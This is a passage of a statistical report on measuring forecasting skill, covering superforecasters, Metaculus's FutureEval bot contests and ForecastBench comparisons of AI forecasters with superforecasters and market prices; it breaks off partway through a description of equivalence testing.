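In their second year, the superforecasters were also more active than members of ordinary teams. They answered an average of 95 questions, compared with 61, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, they were more likely to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. Mellers and colleagues compare the effect of putting top performers together to a "steroid injection".

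Frequent updating improves a forecaster's average score because most events become easier to predict as they approach. But the superforecasters were also ahead when the project compared forecasts from the same stage of a question, so updating doesn't explain their whole lead.

The correlations give a rough idea of how much of the lead came from selection. Suppose the group stayed 2.4 standard deviations above average in the second year. With a correlation of 0.65, selection would account for about 1.6 of these, and something else, such as the elite teams, for the other 0.8. With a correlation of 0.40, selection would account for about 1.0. Mellers likewise concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

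A cleaner experiment would have randomly assigned half of 120 top forecasters to elite teams. Researchers could also compare the fifth-best and sixth-best people in each condition, who had similar scores in the first year but very different second years, but with only 12 such pairs the result would be noisy.

### Aldous's objection

Promoting the top performers each year assumes that a good score is strong evidence of ability. Aldous thinks this assumption deserves scrutiny. In a tournament Aldous simulated, the most accurate contestants never won. If the selection was mostly luck, the elite group's later success would be even better evidence that training and teamwork help.

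But a tournament that is bad at identifying the single best forecaster can still pick out a good group. In Aldous's simulation, the average contestant loses 3 points to inaccuracy. Someone with an error of 0.10, who is more accurate than two-thirds of the field, loses 1 point on average. With about 2 points of good luck, that person might win, finishing about 4 points ahead of the average contestant. They should still finish about 2 points ahead in the next tournament, because only half of the lead was luck.

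The same formulas imply that the 300 contestants' scores in two such tournaments would correlate at about 0.78. Scores across the whole field can therefore be strongly persistent even if luck largely decides who finishes at the very top, because much of the correlation comes from the difference between good and poor forecasters.

### Evidence from people outside the elite teams

Forecasters who always worked alone provide a better test of individual skill, because team discussion can't explain any consistency in their accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 such people from the Good Judgment Project. They split each person's questions at random into two halves of about 21 and found that accuracy on the two halves had a correlation of 0.74. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to a reliability of about 0.85 for the full record.

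However, comparing random halves of a forecaster's questions is an easy test, because both halves come from the same months, when the person may have been unusually attentive, and related questions can end up in both halves. This may be why the correlation between seasons is much lower.

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu used a stricter split in a later IARPA tournament, which assigned people to research groups at random. They compared accuracy on the half of the questions that resolved first with accuracy on the half that resolved later. The correlation was 0.36 among 326 volunteers in 2018 and 0.54 among 547 paid online workers in 2019.

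The paid workers answered an average of 55 questions each, about four times as many as the volunteers. Quadrupling the number of questions would raise a correlation of 0.36 to about 0.69 under the Spearman–Brown formula, so the extra questions could explain the whole difference between the groups. In both groups, accuracy persisted among ordinary participants who had not been selected for skill.

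A strong record doesn't guarantee success on another platform. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions the CSET Foretell tournament, in which a team that included one of the paper's authors had a relative Brier score four times better than the "top forecaster" team's. This is a single result, and luck may have contributed.

### Finding skill with fewer questions

A plain average treats every forecast as equally informative about skill. An easy question can't separate good forecasters from excellent ones, and a 70% forecast made three months before an event may show more skill than the same forecast made the day before.

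Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, estimates the properties of the questions and the ability of the people at the same time. In a common version for right-or-wrong answers, the probability that a person answers correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates people whose abilities are near b. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1. If its discrimination is 2, a person with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly and a person with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. If its discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of who is better.

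Himmelstein and colleagues adapted the method to probability forecasts:

1. Convert each Brier score into an accuracy between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.
2. Transform the accuracies so that they are closer to a bell curve. An accuracy of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1.
3. Fit this model to all the forecasts at once:

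accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀) × e^(−b₂t) + λθ + error

The time left before the question resolves is t. Typical accuracy is b₀ long before the outcome and b₁ just before it, and b₂ controls how quickly it changes between the two. The forecaster's ability is θ, and λ measures how much ability matters on that question. If typical accuracy is 0.2 three months ahead and 1.0 on the last day, a forecast that scores 0.8 is impressive three months ahead but below typical on the last day.

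They also tried a simpler model that adjusts for the question and the timing but doesn't estimate how informative each question is. To compare the methods, they used earlier questions to predict people's accuracy on a final set. These are the correlations:

| Ability estimate | 2018 volunteers | 2019 paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average, adjusted for question difficulty | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Adjusted for question and timing | 0.36 | 0.55 |
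| Item response model | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Both models that account for timing did significantly better than the average, but the difference between them wasn't significant. The simpler one runs in seconds, while the item response model can take an hour or more. The measure of accuracy on the final questions also adjusted for timing, which may have favoured both models.

Atanasov and Himmelstein's results were less encouraging. In their Good Judgment Project data, item response estimates were very consistent between halves, at 0.89, but correlated at only 0.22 with ordinary accuracy scores on other questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that item response models work best when most people answer most of the questions. When people answer only a few, a simple score adjusted for difficulty may be more practical.

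### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have equal scores for different reasons. A 2021 model by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers divides the sources of accuracy into bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the extent to which forecasts vary with the outcome. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

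Suppose half of a contest's events have an 80% chance of happening and the other half a 20% chance. On the single-outcome scale of earlier sections, perfect forecasts would have an expected Brier score of 0.16:

| Forecaster | Says for 80% events | Says for 20% events | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 90% | 30% | 0.17 |
| Noisy | 70% or 90% at random | 10% or 30% at random | 0.17 |
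| Uninformed | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Subtracting 10 points from every forecast would correct the biased forecaster. That wouldn't help the noisy one, but averaging four independent forecasts of the same quality would cut the noise penalty from 0.01 to 0.0025. The uninformed forecaster needs better evidence.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project and found that training, teamwork and the elite teams all improved accuracy partly by reducing noise. So someone can become a better forecaster without learning anything new about world politics. The model compares groups of forecasters, so it is better suited to explaining why superforecasters did well than to ranking them individually.

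### Signals that arrive before the outcomes

Past accuracy can't be used to judge forecasters until some of their questions have resolved, which can take years for long-range questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein tested which other signals predict accuracy, using the same 515 people who forecast alone. They measured most of the signals on one half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half. The last column assumes normal distributions and converts each correlation into the chance that the better of two people on that signal is also the more accurate.

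| Signal | Correlation with accuracy | Picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | 77% |
| Agreement with the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 | 70% |
| Agreement with the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 | 67% |
| Making small updates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Updating often | 0.32 | 60% |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 59% |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 | 53% |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% |

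Agreement with the crowd works through proper proxy scoring, which Witkowski, Atanasov, Ungar and Krause introduced in 2017. It scores a forecast q against the crowd's combined forecast c instead of the outcome. If the crowd's errors average zero and are independent of the forecaster's, the expected squared distance is:

average of (q − c)² = (q − p)² + average of (c − p)²

The first term is the forecaster's own penalty for inaccuracy, and the second is the same for everyone. An ordinary Brier score has the same first term, but its luck comes from a yes-or-no outcome, which is much further from the true probability than a good crowd's forecast usually is. WOMAC, the scoring method from the previous section, uses the same idea. Both methods penalise anyone who knows better than the forecasters they are compared with.

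Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study of 175 forecasters in which scores of this kind were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying strong ones. Such scores are more useful for choosing a reliable group than for finding one exceptional person.

Updating habits are useful because they reflect attention and restraint. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) also found that accurate forecasters tended to spend longer on questions and update more often. In Himmelstein and colleagues' volunteer group, the number of forecasts a person had made best predicted future accuracy until about 40 questions had resolved, and estimated ability was the best predictor after that. Among the paid workers, whose effort varied less, estimated ability was the best predictor as soon as it was available.

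These signals are most useful in combination. Atanasov and Himmelstein used a statistical method that drops redundant predictors and found that agreement with the crowd remained the strongest signal before outcomes were known, followed by willingness to make confident first forecasts. Both still helped when half of the outcomes were known, while intelligence tests, education and self-rated expertise added nothing.

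Better measures of skill help less when the goal is a good combined forecast. In 2018, the unweighted crowd's Brier score was 0.271. Weighting people by their test results and backgrounds improved it to 0.239, and adding the item response model's ability estimates improved it only slightly further, to 0.236.

### What applies to AI forecasters?

Methods that adjust for question difficulty and timing should work for programs as well as people, provided enough entrants answer the same questions. Researchers have already applied item response models to AI systems. *Item Response Theory based Ensemble in Machine Learning* (2019) treats each classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, as a test-taker and each data point as a question. It then combines the classifiers' predictions, giving more weight to the more able classifiers.

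Noise is easier to study in AI forecasters than in human ones, because researchers can run a model repeatedly on the same forecasting question, as they do with benchmark tasks, whereas a person who answers a question twice may remember the first answer.

Early signals of skill need more care with programs, because a program could copy the crowd's forecast and get an excellent proxy score without any skill of its own. If most entrants use the same underlying model, they may also agree because they share its mistakes. Organisers would need to collect forecasts before showing entrants the crowd's view, and to build the crowd from varied systems or people. Frequent small updates take people sustained effort, but a developer can set any program to make them every hour, so they would be weaker evidence of a program's skill.

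The evidence on persistence depends most on the entrant staying the same. A superforecaster in the second year was the same person with another year's experience, but an AI entrant may keep its name after its developer has replaced the model, the instructions and the search tool, so that its old results are those of a different forecaster. If the developer changes nothing, the program will change less than any person would, although its built-in knowledge will go out of date.

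With AI, an evaluator can also run the experiment that the Good Judgment Project didn't. The evaluator can select a strong program, give one copy teammates or better tools, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on the same new questions. The difference between the copies would measure the effect of the added help, and the unchanged copy's lead over the field would show how much of its advantage came from existing skill.

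## Do AI forecasting systems keep their places from one contest to the next?

Forecasting programs, or bots, that do well in one contest tend to do well in later ones, but the order among the leaders changes a lot. The best evidence comes from FutureEval, a series of bot contests that Metaculus has run since July 2024. Each season the bots answer a few hundred forecasting questions, and ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answer about a hundred of them. The number of bots has grown from 55 in the first season to 274 in the summer of 2026.

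### How the contest limits luck

Bots forecast events that haven't happened yet, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. On each question a bot earns a spot peer score, which counts only the forecast standing when the question closes. In Q2 2025 each question stayed open for two hours, so bots couldn't gain much by waiting for news.

Metaculus ranks the bots by the sum of these scores instead of the average. A skipped question adds zero, the same as an average performance, so skipping questions tends to lower a strong bot's rank. In spring 2026, winstonBot came 21st after answering 137 of the 297 questions, and futuresearch came 41st after answering 51, although both had averages high enough for the top five. A leading bot's score typically varies by about 36 points from one question to the next, so its average has a standard error of about 5 points over 51 questions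 and 2.1 points over all 297. A bot that answers few questions can therefore easily get a very high average by luck.

Summing also has a drawback, because it mixes accuracy with how many questions a forecaster answers. On the 99 questions that the Pros also answered that spring, the bot GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.49 points and finished just behind the ninth-placed Pro, who averaged 20.57. The bot had not answered five of the questions, and it would have finished ahead if it had kept up its average on them.

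Groups of related questions are another source of luck, as in the earlier election example. Metaculus cites 15 questions about which countries will confirm cases of a new strain of mpox. It gives each question in a group of N logically related ones a reduced weight:

weight = log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three related questions get a weight of 0.5 each, so they count as 1.5 questions. Six count as 2.4, and 64 count as about six. A question that Metaculus asks again gets half the weight the second time and a third of the weight the third time.

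If the scores in a group of N questions all correlate at r, they contain as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent scores. Metaculus's weighting formula is therefore right for three questions that correlate at 0.5, or for six that correlate at about 0.3. Real groups will differ, and Metaculus acknowledges that the weights are partly a matter of judgement.

The weights greatly changed the standings of 22 September 2024. A bot that used GPT-4o rose from 13th to 6th, partly because the weights reduced the effect of three questions about geomagnetic storms that it had forecast badly. Another bot dropped from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. These moves suggest that the ranks were very noisy under either method.

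A single question can affect a bot's rank just as much. In the same standings, a Claude bot was 40th among the bots but first when Metaculus compared each bot with the Pros. The bot had lost 383 points on a question the Pros hadn't answered, by giving a 1% chance to a music award result that then happened.

### Choosing a team on one set of questions and testing it on another

With dozens of bots in a contest, one of them may beat the Pros by luck alone. Metaculus avoids this problem by making a single comparison between a team of bots and the Pros. Metaculus has used the following procedure since early 2025:

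1. Set aside the questions that the Pros also answered.
2. Rank the bots by their summed scores on the remaining questions (255 of them in Q2 2025).
3. Put the top ten bots on the team.
4. Combine their forecasts on the Pros' questions, taking the median for yes-or-no questions.
5. Compare the result with the Pros' combined forecast.

The comparison uses a head-to-head score, which is simply a peer score with two entrants:

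head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are the ones that the teams gave to what actually happened. A negative average means that the Pros were more accurate.

Suppose a bot with a skill of 12 points averages 17 on the selection questions. Its 5 points of good luck may have put it on the team, but they don't affect how the events in the Pros' questions turn out. Its expected score on the Pros' questions is 12, so the winner's curse inflates only its selection score.

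If Metaculus had chosen the bot team by its members' scores on the questions the Pros answered, the luck that helped those bots get chosen would also have raised the team's result. A bot's average over 99 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. If all 173 bots in the spring 2026 season had been equally skilled, the ten highest scorers would have had an average of about 8 points of good luck. Real bots differ in skill, so luck would have raised the team's score by less than that, but the team lost to the Pros by only 1.25 points that season.

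The method assumes that luck on one set of questions is independent of luck on the other. This is only roughly true, because both sets cover the same few months. If several bots happened to expect a fall in share prices, and prices fell, they could gain on both sets.

Metaculus also announced its main rules before it had the first season's results, so it had less freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The early version also used the bot-only questions to set the size of the team, and in Q4 2024 the team consisted of one bot, pgodzinai.

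### Has the bot team really improved?

These are the bot team's average head-to-head scores. The last one comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is calculated here from the p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
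| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

For scale, suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening and the opponent always says 50%. A forecaster who said 21% or 79% at random would score about −20, and one who said 42% or 58% at random would score about −1.25.

The changes in the bot team's score over the first four seasons could all be noise. The largest, a drop from −8.9 to −17.7, has a standard error of about 7 points. If the team's true score had been −15 throughout, results would vary at least this much roughly 30% of the time.

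The improvement from −20.03 to −1.25 is about four times its standard error, and chance would produce a change this large less than once in 10,000 tries. The 1-point improvement between spring and summer 2026 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

A change in the mix of question types might also have helped the bots, but it would have raised their total by less than 2 points if they had kept their Q2 2025 score on each type. Multiple-choice questions, on which the bots did worst in Q2 2025 with a score of −32.9, fell from 17 of 93 questions to 9 of 99 in spring 2026. The bots' scores improved on every type, although each type had few questions.

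The Pros were still ahead on 64% of the spring questions. If each side were equally likely to win a question, a split that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. The bots made up for it by winning their questions by larger margins. Counting wins is a poor measure of accuracy because exaggerated forecasts can win more questions and still have a worse expected score.

The summer result is closer to zero than the spring result but less precise. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. This doesn't show that the two sides are equal, because the bots' true score could plausibly be as low as −6.6. Someone would get that score by saying 32% or 68% at random for events with an even chance.

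In the individual standings, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring 2026. Wilson reports that only four did in summer. But the number of bots had risen from 173 to 274, so a lucky high score by one of them was more likely.

### Do the same bots return to the top?

The bot team chosen in Q2 2025 had seven bots from outside developers and three that Metaculus ran itself. Three of the seven, pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot, were in the top ten again in spring 2026, when outside developers entered 111 bots and took all ten places. If the ranking had been random, the chance of three or more of the seven returning to the top ten would have been less than 2%.

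manticAI, which belongs to a startup, has the steadiest record. It was third of 45 in Q1 2025, according to Wilson and Bash, then fifth of 96 on the questions used to choose the Q2 team, and fourth of 173 in spring 2026. In a random order, the chance that any bot would be in the top five all three times is under 1%. But a random order is easy to beat, since these fields include hobby projects and bots that run outdated models.

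First place is much less stable. Panshul42 won in Q2 2025 and wasn't among the top ten in spring 2026. GreeneiBot2 was in the top six in Q4 2024, missed the ten-bot team in Q2 2025 and won in spring 2026. Twsummerbot came 8th, 9th and 8th in its first three seasons and was 8th on the list for the Q2 2025 team. The scores are so noisy that even a bot with constant skill would usually change rank more than that, so some of its consistency was probably luck.

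A proper test would correlate the ranks of all the bots in two consecutive seasons. Metaculus's written analyses give places only for the leaders and a few other bots, which is too few for a meaningful correlation. But the spring 2026 results allow a similar test within one season. Subtracting each bot's points on the 99 shared questions from its total gives an approximate score on the other 198:

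| Bot (in order of overall place) | Points on the other 198 questions | Points on the 99 shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| GreeneiBot2 | 3,516 | 1,926 |
| Preseen-Atlas | 3,422 | 1,871 |
| SynapseSeer | 3,194 | 1,799 |
| manticAI | 3,416 | 1,274 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 2,518 | 1,644 |
| cassi | 2,403 | 1,690 |
| pgodzinai | over 2,797 | under 1,205 |
| CumulativeBot | over 2,737 | under 1,205 |
| mmBot | 2,500 | 1,316 |
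| jonahSingerbot | 2,192 | 1,558 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is at most 0.37, which could easily be due to chance with only ten bots. It also understates persistence across the whole field, because the bots in the table were selected for their high totals. A bot that scored poorly on one set of questions needed a good score on the other to be included.

manticAI ranked ninth among the bots on the 99 questions shared with the Pros and fourth on all 297. The two ranks aren't independent, because the 297 questions include the 99. manticAI averaged about 17.6 points on the other 198 questions and 12.9 on the shared ones. The difference of 4.7 points is slightly smaller than its standard error, so it isn't evidence that manticAI was worse at the shared questions.

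The leaders' scores are too close for their order to mean much. The top ten averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question in spring 2026, and their 95% intervals were typically about 8.5 points wide, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Noise alone would typically move a bot's average by about 3 points between two seasons of this length. Losing 3 points per question would have dropped manticAI from fourth to ninth. But GreeneiBot2's average was about ten standard errors above the field's, so it was almost certainly better than a typical entrant.

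### New systems under old names

Developers changed several of these bots between or during contests. manticAI's developers kept modifying their system throughout Q1 2025 and planned to replace its main model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with their own models the following season. Panshul42 switched to a newer Claude model during its winning season. GreeneiBot2's spring 2026 version used GPT-5, which didn't exist when a bot of that name finished in the top six in 2024.

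A steady rank under one name may therefore show that the developer is skilled at rebuilding the bot. That is more useful to someone who subscribes to the company's forecasts than to someone who wants to know whether a particular version is good.

The opposite can also happen, when a bot changes little and its rank falls because the competition improves. Metaculus's own bots use a simple standard prompt, and Metaculus followed two of them through four seasons:

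| Season | GPT-4o bot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 | 13th of 55 |
| Q4 2024 | 17th of 44 | 42nd of 44 |
| Q1 2025 | 44th of 45 | 34th of 45 |
| Q2 2025 | 82nd of 96 | 54th of 96 |

The GPT-4o bot's fall suggests that the field was getting better, even though the bot team showed no clear improvement against the Pros over the same period. The Claude bot's results are harder to explain that way, since it beat a larger share of its rivals in the last season than in the two before.

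Neither bot was a perfect control. Metaculus changed the GPT-4o bot's news source and prompt, and OpenAI updated the model. Ranks also depend on who else enters. New bots start with zero points, in the middle of the table, so each one moves every bot with a negative total down one place.

The best of Metaculus's own bots placed 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four seasons, 10th in fall 2025 and outside the top ten in spring 2026. It was a different bot each time, and each was the best of several. Metaculus ran 11 bots in Q1 2025, 42 in Q2 2025 and more than 60 in spring 2026. With a standard error of 2 points and independent luck, the best of 11 equally skilled bots would have about 3 points of good luck, and the best of 60 would have nearly 5. Luck should have helped Metaculus more as it added bots, so luck doesn't explain the decline.

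A more likely reason is that rivals caught up. Many early entrants avoided the strongest models because they were expensive, which gave Metaculus's simple bots an advantage. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered a survey were using a leading model. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, the software around the model, such as search tools and the method of combining forecasts, then made a much larger difference.

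Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that the best five bots in fall 2025 gained 5 to 11 points per question from this software. It also estimates that leading models improve by about 0.9 points a month, or 3.6 points over a four-month season. Only 5 points separated first from tenth place in spring 2026, so a bot that did not improve for a season could lose several places.

### The same prompt with different models

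Metaculus's own bots provide a cleaner test of persistence when they compete only against one another. They all use nearly the same prompt, and most use the same news service, make five forecasts per question and submit a combined answer. This removes most of the differences between developers, but the prompt has changed slightly over time, so the seasons aren't perfectly comparable.

Metaculus ranked 65 of these bots in spring 2026. These were some of the leaders:

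| Place | Model | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| 4 | o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| 8 | o4-mini, high reasoning | 6.6 | 2.5 to 10.7 |
| 12 | DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 5.9 | 1.8 to 10.0 |

OpenAI's o3 ranked first among the 42 models and variants that Metaculus tested in similarly built bots in Q2 2025. About a year later it still ranked fourth of 65, against newer competitors. Over the same period, the o3 bot fell from second place to below 20th in the main contest, which also included outside developers, as bots with better software and newer models overtook it.

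The order at the top of this table is also uncertain. If the scores' errors were independent, even the 5.4-point gap between first and twelfth would be 1.8 standard errors. Comparing the systems question by question would probably be more precise. GPT-5.1 came first out of 65, so its 11.3 points probably include some luck.

Metaculus has used the same kind of comparison to test search services, giving one model different ways to find news. Over three seasons, no service had a significant advantage and the top scorer kept changing. We would expect this if the services were about equally good and luck decided the winner each time.

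It also tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 by checking forecasts against those of the Metaculus community. The new prompt beat the standard one in that test, but on about 350 live questions in fall 2025 it averaged 2.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the standard prompt. Luck may explain a difference this small, but the advantage from tuning didn't carry over to the new questions.

### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

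The Metaculus Cup is a contest for human forecasters that bots may also enter, although they can't win prizes. Forecasters can update their answers while a question is open, and the site ranks them by their summed peer scores. Metaculus's own bots had these results:

| Cup | Model | Place among all entrants | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
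| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

One bot finished 37th of 551, in the top 7%, but most people answered too few questions to build up a high total. Among the regular forecasters, it was in the bottom third. It did better in the next Cup, finishing near the middle of that group. The spring result belongs to a different bot, so it doesn't show whether the Gemini bot kept its place.

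Outside developers' bots have done better. manticAI came fourth in the fall 2025 Cup, the best result for an AI up to that point, according to *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026). A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, according to de Neufville, who works with the company, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Preseen's two bots had also come second and fifth in that spring's bot contest.

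On 20 August 2026, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of two humans with 621 and 588. The bot cassi was fourth with 557 points, and manticAI was fifth with 533. The last questions could still have changed the order.

The best bot came fourth, then third and then, provisionally, first. As with Metaculus's own bots, these results don't belong to a single entrant, because a different bot led each time. manticAI's fourth place in fall 2025 and provisional fifth the following summer are better evidence of persistence. Its results in the bot contests were similar, though its developers may have changed the system between contests.

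Metaculus cautions that Cup results are noisy because they involve few questions and many comparisons, and de Neufville likens them to exhibition matches. The next Cup runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). If laertes enters it unchanged, its result will be a fairer test of its skill than its summer lead, because nobody will have picked it out for its score on those questions.

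## Have AI forecasters been shown to match expert humans or beat market prices?

The best AI forecasters now score about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two, but the results are too imprecise to show that they are equally good. Most entrants have done worse than prediction-market prices, and as of August 2026 there was no convincing evidence that any AI had done better.

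### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) releases a new set of yes-or-no questions every two weeks. They all concern future events, so the answers can't have leaked into a model's training data. Each set now has 500 questions, half of each type:

- Dataset questions come from regularly updated sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance and a database of armed conflicts. Software fills in a template, for example to ask whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over a certain 30 days. Entrants give up to eight forecasts per question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.
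- Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. Entrants give one forecast per question. On the main leaderboard, they also see the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. Some of the sites combine people's forecasts instead of running a market, and FRI treats the combined forecast as the price.

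*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected forecasts on 200 questions from 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public in July 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's median. The best AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 even though it was given the market prices. All three answered the same questions, and the superforecasters' lead over the AI was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

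The overall score is the average of the market score and the dataset score. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and these counted as much as their 521 resolved dataset forecasts. A few lucky market results can therefore change the overall ranking considerably.

### Comparing entrants who answered different questions

Newer AI systems have answered newer questions, which may be easier or harder than those of 2024, so FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes a different adjustment method for each question type.

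For market questions, FRI subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. If the price is 80% and the event happens, the market scores 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01, for an adjusted score of −0.03.

Dataset questions have no price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the entrants' results, using this model:

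Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + noise

Models that took part in several rounds make it possible to compare entrants who never answered the same question. Suppose the superforecasters beat model A by 0.04 in 2024, model B beat model A by 0.03 in 2025, and model C beat model B by 0.02 in 2026. Together, these gaps put model C 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters. But if each gap has an independent standard error of 0.006, model C's lead has a standard error of about 0.010, so it could easily be noise.

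The calculation also assumes that neither model A's nor model B's skill changed between rounds, although a model's knowledge goes out of date. FRI limits this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that FRI tested the adjustment in simulations. Rankings by adjusted Brier score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores.

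Dominus found with the real data that the market adjustment isn't perfectly neutral. When the market's Brier score is 0.10 worse on a question, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 worse, so subtracting the market's full score gives people too much credit on hard questions. But the superforecasters happened not to benefit from this with their mix of questions, and correcting for it would change their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

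Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown results on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because people find squared errors hard to interpret. They first called it a proper scoring rule but later corrected this. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect an index of 58 if they said 70%, but 70 if they said 100%. This incentive to exaggerate largely disappears when the index comes from an average over hundreds of questions, as it does on the leaderboard.

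The published index also can't be compared across dates, because FRI adds the average difficulty of all the market questions back to a market score before converting it to the index. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder, even though their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed.

### How soon the ranks settle

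FRI waits 50 days before adding a new system to the main leaderboard, because its analysis found that a reliable estimate takes about that long. According to Dominus, FRI found that the correlation between market rankings levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and that around 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay there, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The wait removes much of the early noise, but not enough to determine the order of closely matched leaders.

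A separate preliminary leaderboard shows results sooner, usually about ten days after a system's first submission. It uses only dataset questions and requires at least 225 of them to have resolved. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard. By mid-April only one still did, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out.

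By July the number had risen to 17. FRI considers these early rankings fairly robust, but the 17 submissions are not independent evidence. The top three came from one company, Torchcast. All 17 are also compared with the same set of human forecasts, so if the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, every AI entrant looks better by comparison.

### The parity claim of July 2026

In October 2025, a linear trend suggested that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that this had probably happened, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

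The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

FRI tested whether each of the leading systems differed from the superforecasters in overall accuracy:

| Developer | One-sided p-value | Approximate gap in standard errors |
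|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| xAI (two submissions) | 0.16 and 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 | 1.1 |

None of the p-values is below 0.05, so FRI called the systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters.

FRI cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that the statistical link to them becomes less reliable over time, and that the results could shift as more questions resolve. It also said that the overlapping confidence intervals were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

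Selection is another reason for caution, because Cassi's system was the best of hundreds of entries. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who had predicted that, with enough evaluations, some AI would eventually pass the human score by chance.

### What would show that they are equal?

A high p-value may only mean that there is too little data, as with the leaders on SWE-bench Verified, and data on the market questions is limited. As of 11 August 2026, Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 on those questions and the superforecasters had −0.0173. Dominus's confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each score. The system and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their errors are roughly independent, and the gap of 0.0047 has a standard error of about 0.0124, more than twice the gap.

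With this much noise, an AI that was truly 0.01 worse than the superforecasters would score significantly worse in only about 20% of tests and be statistically indistinguishable in the other 80%. A difference of 0.01 isn't trivial, since Bastani and colleagues estimated that leading models improve by about 0.016 a year.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin, which is the largest difference too small to matter.
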